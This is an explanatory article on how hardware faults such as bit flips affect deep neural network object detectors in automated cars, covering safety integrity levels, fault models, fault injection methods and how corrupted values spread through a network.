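# Safety integrity of deep learning systems under faults and how it is measured

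## Safety integrity, faults and the parts of a neural network they strike

Safety integrity is the likelihood that a safety-related system performs its safety function when required, under stated conditions and for a stated time. In an automated car, one such function is detecting the pedestrians, vehicles and obstacles ahead. This is usually done by a deep neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples. The network runs on chips, which occasionally corrupt a stored or computed value. In *Hardware faults that matter*, Qutub, Geissler and colleagues (2022) ran Faster R-CNN, a widely used object detector, on a street scene from KITTI, a public set of driving images, and flipped one bit in one of the network's intermediate values. The detector then missed every object it had found without the flip. The computation finished without raising an alarm, so the rest of a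 vehicle would have received the same empty list as on an empty road.

Across the detectors and image sets that Qutub and colleagues tested, a random single-bit flip silently changed the detections in only 0.4% to 4.2% of images. They deliberately introduced a fault for every image counted, so a safety estimate also needs the rate at which such faults occur in a real chip.

### Safety integrity levels

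The vocabulary comes from functional safety, the branch of engineering concerned with equipment that must work correctly to keep people from harm. Its general standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. The introductory guide *Functional safety and IEC 61508* (2004) distinguishes what a safety function does from safety integrity, the likelihood that the system performs the function satisfactorily. Braking when a pedestrian is in the path is an example of a safety function. The standard's wording, given in Johnson's *IEC 61508 (Definitions)*, defines safety integrity as a probability and divides the requirement into four safety integrity levels (SILs), with SIL 4 the highest.

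To choose a level, engineers estimate the risk of a hazard without the safety function and compare it with the risk they will tolerate. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1997) defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Each factor of ten between the two risks raises the required level by roughly one. For a function in continuous operation, each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour. Reliability engineers often express these rates in FIT (failures in time), where one FIT is one failure per billion hours of operation.

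| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | The same in FIT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 1 to 10 |

A million cars that each drive one hour a day accumulate a billion hours in 1,000 days. At 10 FIT per car, the upper edge of SIL 4, this fleet would have a dangerous failure about every 100 days. The 1997 text also sets 10⁻⁹ per hour as the lowest rate that anyone may claim for a single system in continuous operation. The SIL bands cover the whole safety function, from camera to brakes, so the computer that runs the network can account for only part of the allowed failure rate. FIT is a unit for any failure rate, including failures that endanger nobody, so a FIT figure means little unless its source defines what counts as a failure.

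Carmakers use a relative of this scheme, the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) of the standard ISO 26262. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, sets out how it works. Engineers rate each hazard on three scales:

- severity, from S1 (light and moderate injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain)
- exposure, from E1 (very low probability of being in the relevant situation) to E4 (high probability)
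- controllability, from C1 (simply controllable) to C3 (difficult to control or uncontrollable)

A table of 36 combinations then gives the level, which depends only on the sum of the three class numbers. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest level; 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower sum carries no ASIL, and ordinary quality management suffices.

Suppose a car fails to detect a pedestrian on a city street. Severity is S3 and exposure plausibly E4. If an attentive driver would normally brake in time, controllability is C2 and the hazard gets ASIL C. Without a driver, controllability becomes C3 and the hazard gets ASIL D. More generally, Lohn notes that automation pushes functions up the scale because fewer people are available to step in. A manufacturer can lower the rating by limiting where the car drives, which reduces exposure.

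SIL and ASIL have no official conversion. An ASIL starts from a qualitative judgement about a hazard, although ISO 26262 also has numerical targets for hardware failure rates. Lohn's rough comparison puts ASIL D near 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, B and C near 10⁻⁷, and A near 10⁻⁶.

### Random faults, systematic faults and functional insufficiencies

A detector can miss the same pedestrian for different reasons. A particle from cosmic radiation may flip a bit in the chip's memory. A programmer may have swapped height and width in the code that resizes the camera image. Or the network may never have learned to recognise a person half hidden behind a pushchair.

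The particle strike is a random hardware fault. Nobody can predict when it will happen, but engineers can estimate its rate and so calculate failures per hour. The swapped dimensions are a systematic fault. According to the entry *Random Failure* in the IADC Lexicon, a drilling industry glossary that reproduces an ISO definition, a systematic failure occurs with probability 1 once certain conditions are met. The resizing code goes wrong every time it handles an image of the wrong shape. The half-hidden pedestrian is a functional insufficiency, meaning a limitation of the design or the trained model that causes wrong outputs even when the hardware works correctly and the code does what its programmer intended.

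Each cause requires different evidence. For random hardware faults, an engineer can add up component failure rates and compare the total with the SIL band. This method is hard to apply to systematic faults. Lohn cites the aviation software standard DO-178C, under which the likelihood of a software error cannot be quantified as random hardware failures can. Standards therefore address systematic faults mainly through rules for development, such as reviews, tests and stricter methods at higher levels. Functional insufficiencies require evidence of how the model performs in the situations it will encounter in use.

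### From fault to failure

Dependability engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures, following *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A fault is the cause, such as a defect or a disturbance. An error is the wrong internal state that results. A failure occurs when the system's service departs from correct service. In the KITTI example, a real particle strike would be the fault, the corrupted intermediate value the error, and the empty list of objects the failure.

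The chain from fault to error to failure can stop at any step. A memory cell stuck at 1 causes no error while the bit it should hold is 1, and Avižienis and colleagues call such a fault dormant. An undetected error is latent, and it may stay in the system permanently. They give two reasons why an error may never cause a failure: the system may contain redundancy, intentional or not, or it may never use the wrong value, for instance because a new value overwrites it first.

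The chain also repeats from one level to the next. The detector's failure is an external fault for the planning software, which computes with a wrong list and may choose a wrong path. If the car then drives towards a person, the car itself has failed. A claim about "failures" therefore needs to name the system that failed. A detector failure in one frame may be only an error inside the car, and later frames may remove it.

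Faults also differ in how long they last. A transient fault is a short disturbance that corrupts a value without damaging the circuit. A permanent fault is lasting damage, which researchers often model as a bit stuck at 0 or 1. An intermittent fault, in common hardware usage, comes and goes at the same place, for example when a marginal circuit gives wrong results only at some temperatures. Avižienis and colleagues use "intermittent" more broadly, to cover both transient physical faults and design faults that nobody can reliably reproduce, so readers need to check which meaning a paper uses.

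Some silent errors have causes other than radiation, the textbook cause of transient faults. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021) reports that Facebook found hundreds of processors in its data centres that produced wrong results without any signal. The errors were repeatable and came from characteristics of the individual devices. Because the search covered data-centre processors rather than car computers, it gives no rate for vehicles, but it shows that a fault model with only random, one-off flips omits repeatable errors that occur in practice.

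Once a fault has struck, the usual classification has five outcomes.

| Outcome | What happens | Example in a detector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Masked | The fault has no effect on the output | A flipped bit changes a value so slightly that every detection stays the same |
| Corrected | A mechanism finds the error and restores the right value | Error-correcting memory repairs a flipped bit |
| Detected unrecoverable error (DUE) | The system notices an error that it cannot correct | The calculation yields an invalid number, and a check reports it |
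| Hang or crash | The computation stops or never finishes | No list of objects arrives for the current image |
| Silent data corruption (SDC) | A wrong output appears without any error signal | The objects vanish from the list |

The silent case worries safety engineers most, because nothing prompts the car to react. After a DUE, the car can at least discard the image or hand over to a backup, and a timer can detect a hang. Both can still be dangerous, for example if the car loses its detector for a second at motorway speed.

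The line between "masked" and "silent data corruption" is less clear in practice than in the table. A bit flip may move a box by one pixel or lower the detector's confidence from 0.93 to 0.92, and only some researchers count such changes as corruption. Qutub and colleagues complain that differing definitions make many earlier results hard to compare. Their image-level metric, IVMOD, counts a silent corruption when the fault changes the number of false or missed objects in an image. The reported percentage of silent corruptions therefore depends on the definition as well as the hardware and the network.

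### Weights, activations and where they sit

A neural network consists of layers. Each layer takes in a block of numbers, combines it with numbers fixed during training, and passes the result to the next layer. For one output value the calculation is

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x values are pixels or results from an earlier layer, the w values are the weights, b is another learned number called the bias, and f is a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The result a is an activation. Unlike the weights, activations change with every image. Papers on hardware faults often call activations "neurons", so a "neuron fault" in those papers is a corrupted activation.

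The detectors discussed here do most of their computation in convolutional layers. Each layer slides small grids of weights across the whole image, so a single weight helps compute activations at many positions. Qutub and colleagues injected all faults into convolutional layers and ran separate experiments for weights and neurons.

Weights typically sit in main memory, and the chip copies portions of them into on-chip buffers, which are small, fast memories close to the arithmetic units. Activations also pass through on-chip buffers on their way from one layer to the next. The arithmetic units multiply, add and keep the running sum in registers, tiny stores inside the units themselves. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2022) point out in their survey *Fault-Tolerant Deep Learning* that faults in the buffers can corrupt inputs, weights and intermediate results, while faults in the computing logic corrupt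 the calculation directly.

Memory protection may not cover the registers, because designers usually apply error-correcting codes only to selected memory elements to save cost. *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (2025) reports simulations of bit faults in the registers of a neural network chip design. The 32-bit registers that hold running sums were among the most vulnerable. The test networks were small image classifiers, so the same ranking may not hold for a large detector on another chip.

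A fault's location also affects how long the error lasts. A corrupted activation normally disappears when the chip processes the next image. A corrupted weight stays wrong until something rewrites it, even if the disturbance lasted only a few nanoseconds. Qutub and colleagues removed each flip after a single image in their transient-fault experiments. This is reasonable for measuring one image at a time, but a car that loads its weights at start-up and has no error correction could keep the same flip for the rest of the journey.

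### What a detector reports

An object detector produces a list of detected objects, whereas an image classifier gives one answer for the whole picture. A fault can therefore corrupt some of the detector's entries while the others stay correct. Each entry has a rectangular box, a class such as "car" or "pedestrian", and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. Software normally discards entries whose score is below a chosen threshold.

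Evaluators score the list by comparing it with boxes that people drew around the real objects. They measure how closely two boxes agree using intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not overlap have an IoU of 0. For a match, Qutub and colleagues require an IoU of at least 0.5 and, in their strict setting, the same class.

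Suppose a pedestrian's true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall. If the detector draws a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right, the overlap is 3,000 square pixels, the combined area is 5,000, and the IoU is 0.6, which is high enough to count as a true positive. If the box is 20 pixels off, the IoU drops to 0.33. The evaluator then records both a false positive, because the reported box matches no real object, and a false negative, because the real pedestrian has no matching box.

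That score might seem harsh, since the car still detected someone in roughly the right place. A wrong class has the same effect on the score. Qutub and colleagues note that safety may depend less on the exact class than on the position, and their method allows looser matching. A false negative can let a car drive into something, and a false positive can make it brake or swerve unnecessarily. How dangerous either error is depends on the scene, which the counts don't take into account.

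### Why a trained network strains the usual method

The usual method assumes that engineers can write down what a component should do and check whether it does. Lohn compares two ways to build automatic braking. In conventional software, a designer decides how the vehicle responds to its radar and its speed, and reviewers can read those decisions in the code. With a trained network, the designer makes no such explicit decisions, so reviewers can't find a rule for a particular case, such as a pedestrian behind a pushchair, by reading the weights. The responses emerge during use, after testing and certification have finished.

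The taxonomy of Avižienis and colleagues copes with this fairly well, because it defines failure relative to the system's intended function and allows for the written specification itself being wrong. Missing a pedestrian with a pushchair is a failure even if no requirement mentions pushchairs, but the taxonomy provides no way to find all such cases in advance. The standards are only starting to adapt. The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010, and IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft for voting, adds definitions for artificial intelligence.

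Networks also make mistakes on fault-free hardware, and far more often than safety engineers are used to. Lohn noted that the best image classifiers in 2020 still misclassified more than one image in a hundred, even when the test images came from the same source as the training images. A detector that handles ten images per second processes 36,000 an hour. To stay below the upper limit of SIL 1, it would have to make fewer than one dangerous error per 3.6 billion images.

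That comparison is too severe. It treats every wrong answer as dangerous and every image as a fresh trial, but a car sees the same pedestrian in many consecutive frames, and object-tracking software can compensate when the classifier misses the pedestrian in some of them. Lohn concedes that the target is perhaps unfair, since the classifiers already beat humans on that test. Still, the gap is more than seven orders of magnitude, which is too large to dismiss, and better chips would not close it.

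The model's own mistakes also complicate the study of hardware faults. A detector may miss a cyclist without any fault, and a fault occasionally produces a box that happens to fit a real object. Qutub and colleagues therefore run the same network on the same image with and without the fault, and attribute only the difference to the hardware. Because this comparison leaves out the mistakes the network makes without a fault, a poor detector can still score well on it.

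## How hardware faults are modelled, from the circuit to the software

In the KITTI example, Qutub and colleagues flipped a bit in a number that their software could reach. Real faults start in transistors, wires and storage elements that no program can address. By the time the effect reaches the software, one disturbance may have changed a single bit or wiped out a whole block of results. Researchers therefore have to assume where and when faults strike and how they change values, and these assumptions form the fault model. Fault injection means deliberately corrupting a real or simulated system and observing the effect.

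Researchers inject faults at several levels of detail. Injecting them close to the circuit gives more realistic results, but these are slow or expensive to obtain. A test close to the software takes a fraction of a second but depends on guesses about the circuit.

| Level | What researchers corrupt | What they can observe | What they miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beam test | A physical chip, by exposing it to particles | Wrong outputs, crashes and hangs | Where the fault struck and how it spread |
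| Gate level | One connection in a simulated circuit of logic gates | Any signal in the circuit | Whole networks, which take too long to simulate |
| Register-transfer level (RTL) | One bit in a simulated register, in a chosen clock cycle | The path from the register to the output | The individual gates between registers |
| Instruction level | The result of an instruction on a real processor | The program's output | Direct hits on hardware that instructions cannot reach, such as schedulers |
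| Network software | A weight or an activation | The result of every layer | The hardware, including which values share a circuit |

### What each level involves

Testing hardware in a particle beam is the closest substitute for waiting years for natural radiation to cause faults. *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues, 2022) describes tests of graphics processors (GPUs), which run many neural networks, in neutron beams at two laboratories. The beam delivered about 3.5 million neutrons per square centimetre every second, compared with about 13 every hour at sea level. Errors still occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 program runs, so two particles would hardly ever corrupt the same run. Watchdog timers restarted programs that hung.

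A particle beam also strikes circuits that no injection tool can reach, but researchers see only the final output. To learn more about how faults reach that output, Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues had the GPUs multiply large matrices, an operation that makes up 70% to 86% of the work in the networks they tested. In most cases a single particle corrupted several elements of the result, often in a row, a column or a rectangular block. They attribute the blocks to faults that disrupt the scheduling or execution of many parallel threads. Their published error rates are relative because they withheld the absolute figures as business-sensitive.

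Simulation can show how a fault travels from the circuit to the software. A gate-level model contains every logic gate and the connections between them. A register-transfer level (RTL) model is coarser and describes the chip's registers and what each of them receives in every clock cycle. Both require a lot of computing time and the chip's design files, which manufacturers seldom publish. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues cite an estimate of 480,000 hours to evaluate one configuration of their matrix multiplication at RTL.

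*ENFOR-SA* (Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of that simulation time by simulating only the chip's grid of arithmetic units. Simulating the first layer of ResNet50, an image classifier, took an hour and 16 minutes with a model of the complete chip and under six seconds with a model of the grid alone. For fault injection, the method runs only one small piece of one matrix multiplication through the RTL model, while ordinary software computes the rest of the network. A test campaign then takes only 6% longer on average than one done purely in software. The method covers faults in the arithmetic grid but not in the memories and controllers around it.

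Another option is to load the design onto a reprogrammable chip (an FPGA) and inject faults while it runs. *Late Breaking Result* (2025) describes this for NVDLA, NVIDIA's open-source neural network accelerator design. The researchers forced wrong values onto selected multipliers while the chip classified small images, and accuracy fell as they corrupted more multipliers. The chip ran 2.5 times as fast as one thread of a desktop processor.

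Instruction-level tools need no design files. NVBitFI, for example, changes the result of a chosen instruction while a program runs on a real NVIDIA GPU. It cannot inject faults into the scheduler, but researchers can use it to imitate their effects. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues extended NVBitFI to corrupt a result in all 32 threads of a warp, the group of threads that a GPU runs in step, because earlier RTL simulations had shown that a single fault could affect all of them.

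At the top level, tools such as PyTorchFI and TensorFI change values inside the software frameworks used to build and run networks. This method takes the least computation and is one of the most common, so its assumptions are worth examining.

### The usual software model

The standard recipe is to pick a weight or an activation at random, pick one of its bits at random, flip it, and compare the network's output with that of a fault-free run. For permanent faults, the bit stays stuck for every image. The recipe assumes that:

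- each fault changes one bit of one value
- every bit position is equally likely to be hit
- only one fault is present at a time
- every fault reaches a value that exists in the software

Ruospo, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability of Deep Neural Networks*, modelled permanent faults in the weights of Tiny YOLO, a small object detector. They defined each fault by the layer, the connection whose weight it corrupts, the bit, and whether that bit is stuck at 0 or at 1. With about 8.8 million weights of 32 bits each, this gives some 565 million possible faults. They tested a random sample because processing one image took about 200 milliseconds, so trying every fault on a single image would have taken three and a half years.

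This method needs no knowledge of the hardware, so a team can compare networks before choosing a chip. But Ruospo and colleagues concede that the accuracy of such fault models "is not very high". Faults that affect several bits are becoming more common as transistors shrink, but nobody has a statistical basis for choosing among the practically infinite combinations of affected bits. An arbitrary choice can make the network look much safer or much more fragile than it is.

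A stuck weight in software also represents only one kind of permanent damage, a broken memory cell that stores only that weight. A broken bit in an arithmetic unit can corrupt every weight that passes through the unit, across multiple layers.

### What silent corruption looks like in a GPU

*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence against the standard method. The team, led from NVIDIA, simulated a production data-centre GPU at gate level, reduced to two of its many streaming multiprocessors (SMs), the units that do a GPU's computing. In each run they held one connection at 0 or 1.

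Real defects can also short two wires together or delay a signal, but commercial simulators generally do not support these faults. Tung and colleagues argue that the choice of fault model makes little difference to the pattern of errors, since most localised defects would spread through the same downstream logic. This is reasonable for a defect at a single point, but they did not test it by injecting other kinds of fault.

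They wrote 63 micro-benchmarks, small programs that each perform one operation, such as addition or matrix multiplication, in one number format. The campaign used more than three million simulator hours and produced about 25,000 cases of silent data corruption and 28,000 detected errors or hangs. For each silent case, they compared the program's output in memory with the output from a fault-free run. They found about 600 million wrong values across all cases.

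| Type of wrong value | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Zero instead of the correct value | 50.68% |
| Another valid but wrong number | 48.31% |
| Infinity, or NaN ("not a number", the marker for an invalid result) | 1.01% |

Software can easily check for NaN and infinity, but Tung and colleagues conclude that such checks may catch only a small subset of silent corruptions. However, the percentages count wrong values, not faults, and one fault produced about 24,000 wrong values on average. A single NaN among them is enough to raise an alarm, so the share of faults that a check would catch could be well above 1%. The published totals are not enough to determine that share.

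Tung and colleagues attribute the large share of zeros mainly to faults in control logic that stop an operation from happening, so the output memory keeps its initial zeros. If a program reuses its memory, the output might instead contain old results. These would be just as wrong, but they could look like plausible activations from an earlier layer or image.

Single-bit flips accounted for at most 40% of the valid but wrong numbers in every part of the chip, and many values had an intermediate number of flipped bits. Tung and colleagues contrast this with reports on ordinary processors, in which 72% to 98% of corruptions were single-bit flips. Flips were most frequent in the least significant bits and rarest in the exponent, the part of a floating-point number that sets its scale. Eight bits of a 32-bit number form the exponent, so a software tool that flips one uniformly chosen bit per value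 puts a quarter of its flips there. Such a tool therefore flips fewer bits at a time than faults in this GPU do, and it hits the exponent, where flips do the most damage, more often.

The wrong values also recurred in memory every 2, 4, 8 or 16 positions, depending on the faulty unit and the number format. This is probably because groups of threads share the same circuits. Faults in control logic often corrupted 20% to 75% of an SM's output, mostly with zeros. Each fault in the arithmetic units corrupted fewer values, but these units take up most of the chip's area and so have more places where a defect can occur.

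Some of these results may not apply to a car. The study covers only permanent faults, and the simulated GPU had error-correcting codes (ECC) on its caches and memory, so ordinary memory bit flips have little effect on the results. The micro-benchmarks show how an operation goes wrong, but a whole network might mask or amplify the error. Tung and colleagues also discarded fault sites that the test inputs could not reach, which cut the candidates from 6,925 to 1,507 in one benchmark. Their percentages therefore describe silent corruption after it has occurred and cannot be used as the probability that a random defect causes it.

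### Deriving software faults from the chip's structure

Tung and colleagues remark that transient faults, unlike permanent ones, can be treated as bit flips in memory. Earlier work on accelerators suggests that this is true of only some transient faults. In *FIdelity*, He, Balaprakash and Li (2020) studied brief flips in flip-flops, the one-bit storage elements that make up registers. They wanted to predict which software error each flip would cause without having to simulate the chip every time.

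Their method relies on the fact that an accelerator does one job in a fixed order. Most of its registers hold something that also exists in the software, such as an input, a weight or a running sum. The accelerator's schedule determines which outputs use a given register in a given clock cycle. From a block diagram and the schedule, He and colleagues work out the largest number of outputs that one flip can corrupt, which they call the reuse factor. In simple cases it is

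reuse factor = multipliers that receive the value × cycles for which each multiplier uses it

In one NVDLA configuration, 16 multipliers work in parallel on 16 output channels. Each input value goes to all of them for one cycle, so a bit flip in that input corrupts the output at the same image position in all 16 channels. Each weight goes to only one multiplier, which keeps it for 16 cycles. A bit flip in the stored weight corrupts up to 16 neighbouring outputs in a single channel, depending on when in those cycles it occurs.

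He and colleagues then translate each type of flip-flop into a software fault. For a convolutional layer in NVDLA, the translation is as follows.

| What the flip-flop holds | Share of flip-flops | Equivalent fault in software |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input or weight on its way into the on-chip buffer | 7.3% | One flipped bit, which affects every output that uses the value |
| Input between the buffer and the multipliers, or inside them | 16.2% | One flipped bit, which affects 16 outputs |
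| Weight between the buffer and the multipliers, or inside them | 21.6% | One flipped bit, which affects up to 16 outputs |
| Running sum or output | 37.9% | One flipped bit in one running sum or output |
| Local control, such as a "result is valid" signal | 5.7% | A random value in one output |
| Global control, such as the layer's dimensions | 11.3% | Failure of the whole computation |

The standard method gives the right pattern for faults in the 7.3% of flip-flops that feed the buffer and, at best, the 37.9% that hold sums or outputs, but the wrong pattern for faults in the remaining 55%.

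To validate the translation, He and colleagues ran 60,000 RTL injections on layers from five kinds of network. Of these, 10,028 produced wrong layer outputs or a time-out. For all 8,262 such faults in data registers, the software version produced the same wrong values in the same outputs. For the 138 in local control, it identified which output was wrong but not the exact value, which it replaces with a random number. Only about 9.5% of the faults injected into global control were harmless, so assuming that every such fault causes a failure is slightly pessimistic. These results are strong evidence that the translation is accurate for NVDLA, but Tonetto and colleagues point out that nobody had validated the method this way on a systolic array, the other common accelerator layout.

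He and colleagues then ran 46 million software injections on five networks and converted the results into failure rates. They took a published rate of 600 FIT per megabyte of flip-flops, discounted the time that registers sit idle, and multiplied by the chance that a flip spoils the output. This gave 9.5 FIT for the YOLO object detector. According to He and colleagues, ASIL D allows under 10 FIT for the entire chipset of a self-driving car. NVDLA's flip-flops occupy about 2% of the chip area, so the researchers allotted the flip-flops 2% of that limit, or 0.2 FIT. The unprotected accelerator's failure rate was nearly 50 times this allowance.

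Global control caused the largest part of the excess. But even when He and colleagues assumed perfect protection for global control, the three networks they checked stayed above 0.2 FIT. For YOLO, they count any time-out and any change of more than 10% in the detection score as a failure, so 9.5 FIT is not an estimate of dangerous failures. Dividing the allowance by area is only a convention. Still, a factor of 50 allows for considerable error in both the failure definition and the division by area.

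### Faults in systolic arrays

A systolic array is a grid of cells. In every clock cycle, each cell multiplies two numbers, adds the product to a running sum and passes data to its neighbours. Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) uses a 256 by 256 grid. How far an error travels depends on which values move between cells. In some arrays the weights stay in place while activations move across and sums move down, and in others the sums stay in place while the weights move.

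*Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* covers an array with fixed weights. The researchers flipped one random register bit in a random clock cycle and compared the result with a fault-free run. Flips in the 32-bit accumulators, which collect the sums at the bottom of each column, changed the classification in up to about 25% of cases for a simple three-layer network that reads handwritten digits. For LeNet, a small convolutional network, the maximum was about 2.5% on the same digits and 30% on small colour photographs. Flips in the 8-bit registers almost never changed the classification.

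The researchers say the accumulators stand out because a wider register can hold a larger error and because an accumulator keeps its sum for many cycles, which leaves more time for a bit to flip. After the accumulators, the chip rounds each sum to 8 bits, which can remove small errors and limit large ones. The researchers attribute the rise from 2.5% to 30% to LeNet's lower accuracy on the photographs (70.8%, against 98.6% on the digits), since a smaller error can change an uncertain network's answer. This is plausible, but the images and the network's input layer also changed and may have contributed.

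Tonetto and colleagues studied an array in which each sum stays in its cell, and they also injected faults into its control signals. Each cell has a "valid" signal that makes it process the current inputs. If a fault clears this signal for one cycle, the cell skips one multiplication and its sum is slightly off. Another signal makes the cells pass their sums downwards, which should happen only before and after the calculation. If a fault sets it too early, the cell takes over the sum of the cell above and forwards the same signal to the cell below. The error then runs down the column, so a fault near the top does the most damage. Flipping bits in a finished layer output would reproduce this pattern only by chance.

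For permanent faults, Kundu, Soyyiğit and colleagues, in *High-level Modeling of Manufacturing Faults in Deep Neural Network Accelerators*, derived formulas for a TPU-like array. Suppose that bit p of a cell's weight register is stuck. The error it adds to the column's sum is

error = ±2ᵖ × x

where x is the activation that the cell receives. The error is positive for a bit stuck at 1 and negative for one stuck at 0. There is no error if the weight already has that bit value or if the layer is too small to use the cell. Later steps, such as rounding, can still remove an error that does occur.

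A bit stuck at 1 in a cell's adder behaves worse. The cell produces an output in every clock cycle, even when it has no data to process, and each of these outputs contains the stuck bit. They flow down the column and pile up in the final sum, which Kundu and colleagues call leaking. For a layer with N neurons and a faulty cell in row r, counted from the bottom, the total error is

error = (2N − r + 1) × 2ᵖ

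With four neurons, a fault in the bottom row, and a stuck bit worth 8, the column's sum is off by 64, whereas one wrong addition would shift it by only 8.

Kundu and colleagues used a model checker, a program that checks every possible case, to calculate the probability of a wrong output. The probability rose with the number of layers, because every layer passes through the same broken cell. It generally also rose as the fault moved closer to the bottom of the array, where fewer cells remain to mask it. Their model had only 4 by 4 cells and 4-bit weights, so the formulas are more useful than the probabilities. Other hardware requires different formulas. Liu and colleagues describe memory made of memristors, devices that store a number as an electrical resistance. A stuck cell in this memory fixes a weight at one end of its range.

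### When a single flipped bit is a good model

The single-bit model works best for memory without error correction. When a particle flips a stored bit of a weight, every calculation that uses the weight gets the same wrong value. Flipping that bit in software reproduces the error exactly. Ruospo and colleagues defend the model on these grounds for low-cost embedded devices, whose makers may leave out error correction to save money and power.

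With ECC, the errors that remain come largely from logic and control, which is consistent with the beam tests. When Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues switched ECC on, silent corruptions in YOLOv1, an early object detector, fell by only 21%, while the share that changed the detections rose from 8% to 61%. Taken literally, these figures would mean that ECC increased the number of harmful errors, but the researchers do not claim this. Their explanation is that ECC mainly removes isolated wrong values and errors along a line and leaves the rectangular blocks, which fits the matrix experiments.

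They also measured how much the single-bit model underestimates the effect of faults on a GPU. They injected four kinds of fault into YOLOv3, a later version of the detector: a flipped bit, a random value, a random value in all 32 threads of a warp, and a zero in all 32 threads. This mixture changed the detections 3.5 times as often as single-bit flips did with 16-bit numbers, and 8.7 times as often with 32-bit numbers. Its results were also close to those from the beam. However, they injected each kind equally often, without evidence that real faults occur in those proportions, and used only images on which the beam had already caused harmful errors. The match is therefore good evidence that a realistic model must include errors across many threads, but weaker evidence for this particular mixture.

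For NVDLA, He and colleagues found that single-bit injection underestimated the failure rate by up to 25 times. Tonetto and colleagues found that flipping bits in software overestimated the failure rate for their systolic array. Across ten image classifiers, these flips changed the network's answer in 2.98% of trials on average, compared with 0.55% for faults injected into the simulated circuit.

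Both results can be right, because the software method makes two opposing errors. It overstates the risk by ignoring faults whose effects disappear inside the hardware, for example when a corrupted weight is multiplied by an activation of zero, and understates it by ignoring faults that corrupt many values at once or disrupt the whole computation. He and colleagues included the global control registers, where nearly every fault is serious, whereas Tonetto and colleagues injected faults only into the cells of the array.

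No fixed correction factor can make software injection results match circuit simulation, because the gap differs even between networks on the same hardware. In tests by Tonetto and colleagues, software injection overstated the vulnerability of GoogLeNet, a convolutional network, by a factor of 1.6 and that of DeiT-T, a small vision transformer, by a factor of almost 11. As a result, DeiT-T appeared ten times as vulnerable as GoogLeNet under software injection, but only about 1.5 times as vulnerable in the circuit simulation.

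As a compromise, Tung and colleagues propose injecting faults in software but drawing them from distributions measured at gate level. Their template divides a layer's output into blocks that match the periodic patterns, then chooses among zeros, invalid values and multi-bit flips at the measured rates. This would be nearly as fast as the standard recipe. But Ruospo and colleagues warn that such patterns depend on the chip and how it schedules work, so a carmaker could not simply reuse statistics from a data-centre GPU. It would need measurements from its own accelerator, or enough design information to derive the patterns as He and colleagues did.

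## How a corrupted value spreads through a network

A hardware fault leaves one or more wrong numbers in a layer. The effect on the network's output, such as a missed pedestrian, depends on how far those numbers are from the correct ones and how the remaining layers process them. Most single-bit errors don't change the output. Those that do are usually very large, and the chip's number format determines how large they can get.

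### How much one bit can change a number

Many networks use 32-bit floating-point numbers, a binary version of scientific notation. One bit holds the sign s, eight bits hold the exponent E, and 23 bits hold the fraction F. The value is

value = (−1)ˢ × 2^(E − 127) × (1 + F / 2²³)

The number 0.5 is 2⁻¹, so its exponent field contains 126 (01111110 in binary) and its fraction is zero. Flipping the top exponent bit adds 128 to the field, and the value becomes 2¹²⁷, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Flipping the lowest fraction bit instead changes 0.5 by only about 6 × 10⁻⁸.

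The format reserves E = 255 for infinity and NaN, and E = 0 for zero and extremely small numbers, so flipping the same bit can have very different results depending on the original value.

| Correct value | Flipped bit | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | Lowest fraction bit | 0.50000006 |
| 0.5 | Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | Sign bit | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | Top exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| 1.0 | Top exponent bit | Infinity |
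| 1.5 | Top exponent bit | NaN |
| 3.0 | Top exponent bit | 5.9 × 10⁻³⁹ |
| 0 | Top exponent bit | 2.0 |

The top exponent bit is 0 for every number between −2 and 2, so flipping it increases the number's magnitude. Outside that range the bit is 1, and flipping it shrinks the number to nearly zero. Most weights and activations are close to zero, where the flip does the most harm.

*Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications* (Li, Hari and colleagues, 2017) describes simulations of single-bit flips in the arithmetic units and buffers of an accelerator running four image classifiers. With floating-point numbers, only flips in the high exponent bits were likely to change the answer, and flips from 0 to 1 did so more often than flips from 1 to 0. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces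 one wrong output of a language model to the same kind of flip, which turned about 0.2 into 6.8 × 10³⁷.

Storing a network's weights as 8-bit integers limits how much a single bit flip can change them. Each weight is a whole number from −128 to 127 multiplied by a scale factor. With a scale factor of 1/128, the weight 0.5 is stored as the integer 64. Flipping its top bit gives −64, or −0.5, and flipping its lowest bit gives 65, or about 0.508. At this scale, no single flip can change a weight by more than 1.0. The smallest possible error is much larger than in floating point, but the enormous errors possible in floating point cannot occur.

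This bound applies only to the stored 8-bit values. The running sums usually have 32 bits, so they can hold much larger errors, as in the accumulators described earlier.

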